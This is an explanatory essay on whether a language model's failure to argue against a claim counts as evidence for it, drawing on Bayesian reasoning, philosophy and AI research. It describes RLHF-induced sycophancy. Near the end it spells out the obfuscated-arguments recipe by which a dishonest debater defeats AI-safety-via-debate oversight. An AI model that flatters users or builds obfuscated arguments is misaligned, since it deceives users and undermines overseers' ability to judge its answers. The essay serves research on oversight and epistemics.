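# Can a model's failure to argue against a claim signal that the claim is true?

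## The question and the argument behind it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will argue against almost any claim on request. People use them this way to test their beliefs, and are tempted to treat poor objections as evidence that a belief is true. Whether they should depends on what the model would have produced if the belief were false.

Suppose a shopkeeper believes that trade on her high street fell because the council raised parking charges. She asks a model for the best case against this. It replies that correlation does not prove causation, that other factors may have played a part, and that shoppers' habits vary. These points would apply to any claim about causes in any town, and she has an answer to each. She ends up more certain that the parking charges caused the fall in trade.

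The shopkeeper is invented, but the practice is common. The University of Kent's *Challenge a claim*, a study exercise, supplies a prompt in which a sociology student asks an AI for three strong counterarguments to the claim that AI will replace most jobs within ten years. In *Really, man?*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, a writer whose post had been poorly received concluded that the argument must have been too strong to refute, because nobody had pointed to an error. The writer had also challenged readers to run the argument through a language model. One reply was that nonsense takes far less effort to write than to refute, which is reason enough for readers to stay silent. That explanation doesn't apply to a model, which answers whenever someone asks, and this is part of the appeal of using one.

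The test can also go against the user's claim. In *i love to be right*, Ruben retells how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent four hours refining a blog post with a language model, then asked it to argue the opposite. Its argument convinced him that the opposite was true. If the model had argued the opposite poorly, he might reasonably have become more confident in the post. But it had helped make persuasive cases for two contrary positions, and at most one of them can be right.

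### How a model comes to answer as it does

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, from which it learns to continue all kinds of text, including bad arguments.

Further training turns this program into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts those picks. Developers then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely, while keeping it close to the original. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how this training affects sycophancy, the tendency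 to side with what the user appears to believe or want, whatever the truth. In the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training. When training is light, replies that endorse a user's false belief become more common if they score higher on average than replies that correct it. A slight preference for agreement among the raters can therefore make the model more sycophantic. The effect almost disappears on questions that the original model already answers the same way regardless of the user's view, so the risk is mostly on questions where its answers vary.

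The lean toward agreement seems modest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies agreed with the user in three public collections of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices collected by the AI company Anthropic, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Much of the lean came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on preferences like these probably pulls a model somewhat toward the shopkeeper's view, and how much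 depends on whose ratings were used. However, she did ask for objections, and a rater might well reward good ones.

Models also signal how sure they are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability a model assigns to its own words, the figure it states when someone asks ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Two measures show how far to trust such signals. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the claims held at 80%, about 80% are true. AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and let C⁺ and C⁻ be the confidence attached to each. Then

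AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻),

the chance that the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only at 1, as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out, could confidence serve as proof of correctness.

A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Overstating every confidence by the same amount makes a calibrated model miscalibrated without changing its AUROC. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before RLHF and similar training, which tends to damage calibration even when it improves accuracy.

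### What failing to argue against a claim can mean

A no-objection result occurs when a model asked to argue against a claim, or to find an error in an answer, produces no sound objection. That model is the critic. The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and decides whether the claim is right. The shopkeeper was her own judge. Several events can lead people to report a no-objection result.

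The critic may state that it found no error. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) gives a model this option by prompting it to list arguments for and against a claim and to return "N/A" unless it has a valid and convincing one. With such an answer, the critic is reporting on its own search, so the answer's value as evidence depends on how good that search was.

The critic may instead offer only weak objections, which someone then has to grade. The same system also uses a model for this, with a prompt asking how confident it is that each argument makes a compelling case. The wording of a request can determine which kind of failure a user sees. A prompt for three strong counterarguments, like Kent's, leaves little room to answer that there are none, so a critic with no good objections will tend to supply three poor ones.

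An objection may also seem sound until someone answers it. Objections can be answered in a debate, where two models argue for and against an answer before a judge. The result then depends on the defender as well as the critic, and a skilled defender can beat a sound objection. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (2026) suggests a version with one model, which argues for and against its own answer and raises its confidence if the supporting arguments consistently outweigh the opposing ones.

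Agreement is easy to mistake for any of these. A model that tells the shopkeeper she is right has given a verdict, but it may never have looked for an objection. Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what its Claude models write when playing devil's advocate, as Zvi mentions in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The strength of an objection written in that role does not show whether the model accepts the claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a grading scale that separates agreement from a failure to object. It runs from strong challenge to explicit validation, with intermediate grades for a neutral reply and for one that merely leaves out a relevant concern.

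High confidence in a claim is different from a failure to argue against it, because a model can state a confidence level without searching for objections. That number may also be badly off. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models could answer from a supplied text and decline when the text did not allow an answer. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best calibrated model in the comparison, was right 68.5% of the time when it stated 95% confidence. Stated confidence does carry some information. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones in three mid-sized open models that reason at length before answering. From a single answer, AUROC averaged 0.74 in science and engineering, 0.71 in mathematics and 0.69 in a group of humanities subjects. On law questions it was only 0.57, not far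 above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Finally, a critic may fail to find the flaw in one particular argument for the claim. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines exactly how such a flaw differs from a counterexample to a general claim. A general claim holds that whatever meets a set of conditions H also has a property P, and a counterexample is a case that meets H but lacks P. One counterexample disproves the claim, but the claim can still be true if an argument for it is flawed. If someone argues that 97 is prime because all odd numbers above 1 are prime, the number 9 shows that the reasoning is wrong, but 97 is still prime. The shopkeeper's claim is about the cause of one event, so there can be evidence against it but no counterexample in this strict sense. A critic that checks her argument step by step (charges rose in March, takings fell in April) could accept every step without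 looking at the takings in the next town.

### Armstrong's argument and the replies to it

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the inference a general form in a LessWrong post of 10 July 2013, *The failure of counter-arguments argument*. He asked how a reader can judge a persuasive argument when no experiment or historical record can settle it. His main example was the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. A reader who finds no flaw in such an argument learns only that he can't find one. Armstrong held that if knowledgeable opponents with a motive to expose a flaw have repeatedly tried and failed, their failure is "good Bayesian evidence" that the argument is sound, meaning that it should raise the probability a reader assigns to the argument's soundness, though it is not proof.

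Armstrong reasoned that failed criticism must raise his confidence because successful criticism would have lowered it. A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning the outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If one outcome would lower the probability, the other must raise it. Armstrong then attributed 70% of the strength of the AI risk argument to the failure of counterarguments and 30% to the argument itself. The averaging principle doesn't support these percentages, because it doesn't by itself determine how large the increase is. If critics would hardly ever have succeeded even against a bad argument, their failure raises the probability very little.

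Most of the replies were in effect about how much a failure to refute a claim should shift belief in it. The critics may be poor. One commenter wrote that a computer could generate millions of incoherent attacks on creationism, and that their failure should not change anyone's opinion of it. The same commenter thought that when a hundred experts make the same flawed objection, those after the first few add little. Someone answered that the repetition is informative because it shows that the experts have no better objection. The commenter replied that they may equally have used the first objection that came to mind and looked no further. This possibility seems the most worrying for language models, since asking a single model a hundred times is rather like consulting a hundred experts with the same education.

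Commenters also raised the problem of bias, mostly in the person judging whether the critics have failed. People who hold a belief strongly tend to find every counterargument unconvincing, so their impression that the critics have failed is weaker evidence. Armstrong agreed that this was a judgement call he had made. Someone else asked whether good criticism would have reached readers at all, since whoever controls a discussion can let in only the bad objections. Armstrong thought it reasonable to assume that it would have. Another commenter argued that if experts' failure to refute an argument counts for it, the fact that they remain unconvinced should count against it. Armstrong conceded this, but called it a small worry in the case of AI risk.

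### The five premises

Armstrong wrote about many human experts criticising an argument over years. The shopkeeper has one critic, a few minutes and a bare claim. For the critic's failure to support her claim, roughly the following has to hold:

1. If the claim is false, a search with the effort available can turn up a sound argument against it.
2. The model is able to find that argument.
3. The model states what it finds.
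4. If the claim is true, the model seldom produces an objection that looks as good.
5. The judge can tell a sound objection from an unsound one.

Suppose the parking charges did not cause the fall in trade, and trade fell just as far in the next town, where parking stayed free. Premise 1 requires that somebody recorded the takings there and that the figures are available. Premise 2 requires the model to come up with the comparison and to recall or look up the figures. Premise 3 requires it to include them in its reply, without softening the point because the shopkeeper plainly blames the council. Premise 5 requires her to see that the comparison damages her claim in a way that a general remark about correlation does not. If any of these fails, she may get no objection that persuades her, even though her claim is false.

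Premise 4 concerns the other possibility, that the charges did cause the fall. A fluent critic might still produce an impressive comparison with a town that lost its trade for an unrelated reason. If it does this for true claims as often as it finds real refutations of false ones, a missing objection gives her no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a missing objection is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The claim's final probability also depends on how probable it was before she asked.

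The complaints about poor critics and shared mistakes apply to premise 2, the complaint about controlled discussions applies to premise 3, and the complaint about biased readers applies to premise 5. Commenters in the thread paid little attention to premise 4. One came closest to challenging it by asking why counterarguments should be any less prone to seductive rhetoric than the arguments they attack.

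## How much evidence a missing objection gives

Two rates determine how strongly a missing objection supports a claim. The detection rate, d, is the share of false claims that the critic objects to. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of true claims that it objects to. Only objections that the judge takes seriously count, so the general remarks the shopkeeper received are not objections in this sense.

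### The likelihood ratio

The critic stays silent on a share 1 − f of true claims and a share 1 − d of false ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to apply to odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Write T for "the claim is true", F for "the claim is false", N for a no-objection result, and a vertical bar for "given". Then

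P(T | N) / P(F | N) = [P(T) / P(F)] × [P(N | T) / P(N | F)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In terms of the two rates, it is

(1 − f) / (1 − d).

Suppose a critic objects to 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. A missing objection is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If half the claims of this kind are true, a missing objection raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. If only one in ten is true, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:2, and the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

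When d equals f, the ratio is 1 and silence gives no evidence, which is why premise 4 matters. If d is lower than f, silence is evidence against the claim. This could happen with a critic that shares a popular misconception, since it would object to the truth but not to the misconception.

More often d is greater than f. An objection then multiplies the odds by f/d, which is less than 1, so it lowers belief. But 1 − f is then greater than 1 − d, so the absence of an objection must raise belief, as Armstrong points out. The formula also gives the size of the increase, which can be very small. If a critic never objects to a true claim but catches only 10% of false ones, and a claim is 80% likely to be true, an objection lowers that probability to zero, while silence raises it only to 81.6%.

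*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the same inequality to argue against the motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If tracks around a cabin are more likely when a bear has visited, then finding none makes a visit less likely. Stephens adds two conditions that matter for language models. Someone has to look for tracks, because a person who never looks will see none whether or not a bear came. The searcher also has to consider everything else they know. If a friend staying in the cabin always covers up bear tracks, their absence is no evidence about bears. Similarly, if a model never contradicts its user, its failure to object is no evidence that the user's claim is true.

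### Three ways to miss a false claim

A critic raises a sound objection to a false claim only if premises 1 to 3 all hold for that claim. Each presupposes the one before, so the detection rate is a product:

d = P(a findable refutation exists) × P(the model finds it, if it exists) × P(the model states it, if it finds it).

Suppose the three values are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Their product is 0.504, so the critic misses about half of all false claims even though each value is fairly high. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the likelihood ratio for a missing objection is 0.9 / 0.496, or about 1.8. That raises a claim's probability from 50% to 64%, or from 80% to 88%.

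An objection from the same critic would be much stronger evidence. It would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.1 / 0.504, or about 0.2, lowering the probability from 50% to 17%. Reducing the critic's false alarms would make its silence only slightly more informative, since eliminating them would raise the ratio for silence from 1.8 to just 2.0. Raising the detection rate would help more. To reach a ratio of 10 with the false-alarm rate f still at 0.1, the detection rate d would have to be 0.91, which requires each of its three factors to be about 0.97.

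A critic that has no sound objection to a false claim may still raise an unsound one, which increases the ratio. If it does this 10% of the time, as it does with true claims, d is about 0.55 and the ratio is 2.0. Premise 5 can lower the ratio. If the shopkeeper dismisses half of all the objections she hears, sound or unsound, the rates in the original example fall to 0.252 and 0.05, and the ratio falls to about 1.3.

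### Coding agents that check their own work

The values above are invented. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates for ten language models working as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. Each model attempted the 89 tasks in the TerminalBench 2.1 benchmark three times. One task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent wrote a proof, ran the compiler and got an error message that exposed a mistake.

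For each attempt, Luo and colleagues found the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the state of the computer at that moment, and ran the benchmark's official grader on the solution. Three language models then read the record of the attempt and judged whether the agent's own first round of checks had exposed an error. The agents almost always ran such checks, which flagged 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the right ones, so d was 0.614 and f was about 0.098. Leaving aside the fewer than 1% of checks that gave no usable result, the likelihood ratio of a pass was 0.9025 / 0.3857, or about 2.3.

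Only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right, while 92.65% of those flagged were wrong. The low base rate explains much of why a pass looks worthless here and a flag nearly conclusive, since on average only 31.93% of the first complete solutions were right. The table applies the same check to 1,000 solutions at that base rate and at 90%.

| | Base rate 31.93% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
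| Right solutions that pass | 288 | 812 |
| Right solutions flagged | 31 | 88 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 263 | 39 |
| Wrong solutions flagged | 418 | 61 |
| Share of passed solutions that are right | 52% | 95% |
| Share of flagged solutions that are wrong | 93% | 41% |

The calculated 52% and 93% differ slightly from the published figures because Luo and colleagues averaged each measure over the ten models. At the lower base rate, a pass raises the probability that a solution is right from 32% to 52%, a substantial gain even though the result is close to even odds. At a base rate of 90%, a pass raises it to 95%, but most flags are false alarms. Some of the asymmetry comes from the check itself, since at a base rate of 50%, 70% of passed solutions would be right and 86% of flagged ones wrong.

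The chance that a passed solution is right depends on how often the model's first solutions are right, as well as on how much evidence a pass gives. A pass from Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest of the ten models, was stronger evidence than a pass from GPT-5.5, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.1 compared with 1.8. But Qwen3.5-9B's first solutions were right only 12% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.5. As a result, only 30% of the solutions that Qwen3.5-9B passed were right, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors, perhaps because they were cruder.

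The measured detection rate somewhat overstates how often the agents noticed errors, because the study counted an error as exposed whenever the output showed it, even if the agent missed it. A narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, counted as a pass if it revealed no problem, but such a pass is weak evidence. The agents could run their programs and see what happened. The shopkeeper's critic has no comparable way to test claims about high streets, so its detection rate is probably lower.

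### Asking again

A user who distrusts one silent reply can ask again. How much this adds depends on whether the critic missed the flaw by chance or would miss it every time. Suppose a share h of false claims is beyond the critic, either because no refutation is findable or because the model has a blind spot. Let d now stand for the detection rate on the remaining false claims, and suppose that for each of these the attempts are independent. All n attempts then miss such a claim with probability (1 − d)^n, so

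P(n silent attempts | F) = h + (1 − h)(1 − d)^n.

More attempts shrink the second term towards zero but do not change h. The probability of silence on a true claim is at most 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/h.

The critic from the earlier example, which caught 50.4% of false claims in one attempt, might have h = 0.2 and d = 0.63, since 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.504. The table shows the effect of repeated silence. The third and fourth columns assume no false alarms. The fourth gives the ratio a user would get by wrongly assuming that each new attempt has a 50.4% chance of catching any false claim.

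| Attempts | False claims with no objection | Likelihood ratio | Ratio on the wrong assumption | True claims with no objection if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 90% |
| 2 | 31.0% | 3.2 | 4.1 | 81% |
| 3 | 24.1% | 4.2 | 8.2 | 73% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 4.9 | 33 | 59% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 5.0 | 1,110 | 35% |

A user who began at 50% and made the wrong assumption would be 99.9% sure of the claim after ten attempts that produced no objection. The right figure is 83%, and further attempts would hardly change it. If there is a one-in-three chance that nobody recorded the takings that would refute the shopkeeper, and no other refutation exists, the ratio can't exceed 3 however often she asks. Consulting a different critic helps only to the extent that its blind spots are different.

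More attempts also produce more false alarms. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of producing a spurious objection to a true claim, only 35% of true claims get through ten attempts without one. A user who abandons a claim at the first objection would therefore abandon 65% of the true ones.

Under this formula, false alarms can also make a longer silence weaker evidence. With f = 0.1, the ratio is 1.8 after one silent attempt, about 3 after four, and 1.7 after ten. The ratio eventually falls because the formula assumes that the critic never objects to the false claims beyond its reach, so a long silence becomes more likely for those claims than for true ones. In practice, a critic that raises spurious objections to true claims would probably raise them against those false claims too. If it does so at the same rate, the ratio keeps rising towards 1/h, although long silences become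 rare.

### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers have discussed this inference for centuries as the argument from ignorance, which concludes that a claim is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. In a 1690 passage reproduced in ICAR's *Ignorance*, John Locke described the demand that an opponent either accept a proof or produce a better one. He answered that not knowing a better one does not oblige the opponent to accept it. Textbooks have generally listed the argument from ignorance as a fallacy.

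Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, held that arguing from ignorance is sometimes reasonable. In one of Walton's examples, a railway timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle. A passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there, because a complete timetable would list every stop. The corresponding assumption for a claim under criticism is that somebody would have refuted it if it were false. This requires a detection rate of 1, and no critic in the examples above comes near that.

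Intermediate cases have to be judged using probabilities. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, concluded that the textbook examples of this argument are weak rather than unsound. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is weak because nobody has a test that would probably have disproved ghosts if they didn't exist. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has the same form but can be strong if the trials were good.

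*How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives an example that closely resembles a model's failure to argue against a claim. Someone organising a staff picnic reports that Smith hasn't said he is not coming. This is no evidence about Smith's plans if nobody has replied to the invitation, becomes stronger evidence that he is coming as more people reply, and makes it certain if everybody has replied. Suppose people who will stay away are as likely to reply as anyone else. When half the staff have replied, the likelihood ratio in favour of Smith's coming is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, and when 90% have replied it is 10.

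Hahn and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character in a dialogue should be by an argument. Attributing the evidence to a reliable source instead of an unreliable one raised the average from 3.21 to 5.58. When the character started out "fairly convinced" of the conclusion instead of "sort of" believing it, the average rose only from 4.32 to 4.47, though the two wordings are similar in strength. In a second experiment, 72 students gave arguments of the picnic form an average of 3.36, but gave 6.16 to the argument that a book was on the library shelf because the electronic catalogue did not indicate otherwise. People seem to distinguish sources that would have reported a problem from sources that might not have.

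### Severe testing

In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) holds that data support a hypothesis only if the hypothesis agrees with them and would, with high probability, have done worse on the test if it were false. That probability is the severity of the test. For a no-objection result, it is roughly the detection rate, so a claim that survives the critic with d = 0.50 has not passed a severe test. Mayo adds that a sincere attempt to find flaws is not enough, which matters here because an honest model that tries hard can still be a poor critic.

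A claim can be probably true without having been severely tested. If the base rate of correct solutions is 90%, a solution that passes the terminal agents' checks is 95% likely to be right, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the base rate. The checks miss 39% of wrong solutions, so on Mayo's account the solution is poorly tested.

Mayo argues that a likelihood ratio alone cannot capture severity, partly because it takes no account of how people select their results. Suppose the shopkeeper asks her critic ten times and quotes only the one reply that contains no objection. With the critic in the table and f = 0.1, more than 99% of false claims and practically all true claims would yield at least one such reply in ten, so the likelihood ratio for that result is about 1.01, not 1.8. Defenders of likelihood ratios can answer that she should have included the nine objections, which would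 have been strong evidence against her claim, but she can do that only if she kept them. Mayo holds that the selection procedure matters even when the record is complete, which many Bayesians deny.

Mayo's other complaint is that a ratio may compare a hypothesis with a poor rival. A single white swan strongly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it does little to rule out "30% of swans are white". The ratio (1 − f) / (1 − d) formally avoids this because it compares a claim with its denial, one of which must be true. But the denial covers many possibilities. If the parking charges did not reduce trade on the high street, the cause may have been a new retail park, falling wages or online shopping. The critic may be good at spotting one of these and bad at spotting another, and d is an average over them, weighted by how probable each is. If the critic considered only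 the retail park, its silence is no evidence against the other explanations.

A user can estimate a critic's detection rate by giving it claims from the same field that she knows to be false and measuring what share it objects to. The share of known true claims it objects to would give its false-alarm rate. Mayo (2019) describes a similar test of scales in *Severity*. After a trip, three scales all showed that she had gained at least 4 pounds. She believed them because all three had registered the extra weight when she stepped on them holding three one-pound books.

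### The no alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes trust a theory because nobody has found another that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that this can be rational even without experimental evidence. One case they have in mind is string theory, whose characteristic predictions lie far beyond the reach of present experiments. They reason by way of Y, the unknown number of alternatives that meet the same theoretical constraints and fit the same data. A failure to find any suggests that Y is small. If Y is small, the theory that scientists did find is more likely to be empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. The proof assumes that:

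1. Given the value of Y, the failure to find an alternative carries no further information about the theory.
2. The difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities, is independent of Y.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two possible values of Y for which the smaller makes both failure (at some level of difficulty) and adequacy more likely.

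Under these conditions, failing to find an alternative raises the probability that the theory is adequate. With slight extensions, the result also holds for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain of it.

Dawid and colleagues point out that failing to find an alternative to a theory also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for current science, and may support that conclusion more strongly than it supports the theory. Similarly, when a critic of unknown quality raises no objection, the claim is more likely to be true, but the critic is also more likely to be poor. Suppose the critic is equally likely to be good, objecting to 90% of false claims (d = 0.9), or poor, objecting to only 10% of them (d = 0.1). Either kind objects to 10% of true claims (f = 0.1), and the claim starts with a 50% chance of being true. If the critic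 doesn't object, the probability that the claim is true and the probability that the critic is poor both rise to 64%.

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question because conditions 4 and 5 already assume that the number of unknown rivals bears on a theory's probability, which an empiricist would dispute. Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample with ten equally probable hypotheses, five of which imply a background hypothesis that the other five contradict. Ruling out one of the first five makes the background hypothesis less likely. Van Basshuysen then revises the probabilities again to reflect that drop, and the four remaining hypotheses that imply the background hypothesis end slightly below their original 10%, despite having fewer rivals. This appears to count the same evidence twice, since the drop results from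 ruling out the hypothesis. A single revision leaves all nine remaining hypotheses at about 11%.

The charge of begging the question is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker against no-objection results. A claim is false if a sound refutation of it exists, whereas it is debatable whether unknown rivals make a theory less probable.

A separate dispute concerns the size of the effect. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argues that the proof cannot guarantee more than negligible support. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that the assumptions needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field. The theorem is compatible with both positions because it establishes only the direction of the change, and the size depends on the probabilities used.

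*When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* (Eva and Hartmann, 2017) extends the proof from missing theories to missing arguments. Suppose a hypothesis is more probable the more good arguments there are for it, and people are more likely to find one when there are more to find. Then failing to find any lowers the hypothesis's probability. If the hypothesis is that a claim is false, failing to find a good argument against the claim therefore supports the claim. Menon rejects the analogy with missing theories. Eva and Hartmann warn against considering only one side, because the absence of good arguments for a claim counts against it in the same way. The shopkeeper should therefore also ask the model for the best case that the parking charges did reduce trade. If the model can't make one, and that failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/1.8, it cancels the likelihood ratio of 1.8 from the missing objection,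 provided the two failures are independent.

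## Whether every false claim has a refutation that can be found

For some false claims, a model can't find a refutation however many times it is asked. If these make up a share h of all false claims, the likelihood ratio from a failure to refute a claim is at most 1/h. This share depends heavily on the kind of claim.

If a programmer says that her program sorts every list of numbers and she is wrong, some list comes out in the wrong order, and that list refutes her. Anyone can check it by running the program, provided the program finishes. Finding the list may still be hard. If the program fails whenever a number appears twice, a few random tests will expose the error. If it fails only on lists containing one particular 64-bit number, a test of a billion random lists, each with 100 numbers, has about one chance in 185 million of including that number. A critic that could read the code might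 spot the special case at once, so whether a refutation can be found depends on what the critic can see as well as on how long it searches.

### Short proofs of "yes" and short proofs of "no"

Other claims may have no short refutation. Suppose a school claims that it can fit its 40 exams into ten sessions without any pupil having two at once. If this is true, a timetable proves it, and a clerk can check the timetable in minutes. If it is false, a refutation has to rule out every possible timetable, and there are 10^40 ways to assign the exams to sessions. Sometimes a shortcut exists. For example, ten sessions can't be enough if the 40 exams include a group of eleven in which every two exams share a pupil. But nobody knows a shortcut that works for every set of exams.

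Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the proof's length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The timetable problem is in NP. Most researchers believe that it is not in coNP, though nobody has proved this. Some problems are in both classes, such as whether a number has a factor below a given limit, since a list of the number's prime factors settles the question either way.

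The difference affects which side should have to produce evidence. A critic's silence about the school's claim is weak evidence, because the claim could be false without having a short refutation. The school could settle the matter by producing a timetable. If the opposite claim, that no ten-session timetable exists, is false, then a timetable is always a short refutation of it, though finding one may take too long.

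### What ideal debaters could settle

Some refutations are strategies for answering whatever the other side does. To refute the claim that Black can win from a position in the board game Go, White needs a good reply to every move Black might make, then to every move after that. Nobody could read all those variations. But a novice can watch two very strong players finish the game and count the score, and the result is good evidence of whether Black can win from that position.

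In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems through a zero-sum debate. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judges which one said the most true and useful things. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as something to test for each kind of question.

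Irving and colleagues studied how far such a procedure could reach in principle by replacing the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. By itself, the program can answer only the questions in the class P. If one debater can give it a proof, it can answer the questions in NP. If an opponent can reply, it can answer questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, this condition holds?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. They proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE includes both NP and coNP, so an ideal debater could convince such a judge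 that the school's exams don't fit.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many lie in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, and she splits it in the same way. After about twenty rounds, she has made a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

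But Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes below one million himself. If the limit is a number with a thousand binary digits, the best known counting methods would take any computer far too long. The proof avoids this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. It therefore shows that every false answer to a problem in PSPACE has a winning line of reply, but premise 1 also requires that someone can find that line with the effort available.

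### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that this gap matters in practice. They had people debate physics problems before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but failed at least one easy physics question. At first, dishonest debaters won by dodging questions or changing what their words meant. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop this. For example, they let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which exposed shifts in meaning.

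One dishonest tactic still worked under the new rules. The dishonest debater gave a long argument in which a few steps were wrong, and neither side knew which. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. To the judge, this looked much the same as a dishonest debater casting doubt on a long, sound argument. In partly worked-out honest arguments of around 30 steps each, the two sides' largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. As far as they could tell, someone could build such a dishonest argument for every physics question they had studied.

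The recipe is as follows:

1. Start with the answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim would support the answer if everyone assumed it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
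5. Defend each of these two points in the same way, and so on.

In formal logic the result is exact. Someone can defend a false claim F by choosing a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to split each assertion again, so that a true assertion yields two true ones and a false assertion yields one true and one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

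A critic that can check only ten of those assertions will miss the false one 99% of the time. If it would find no error in a sound argument of the same length, then its finding no error has a likelihood ratio of about 1.01 in favor of the argument being sound. To reach a ratio of 10, it would have to check 922 of the assertions.

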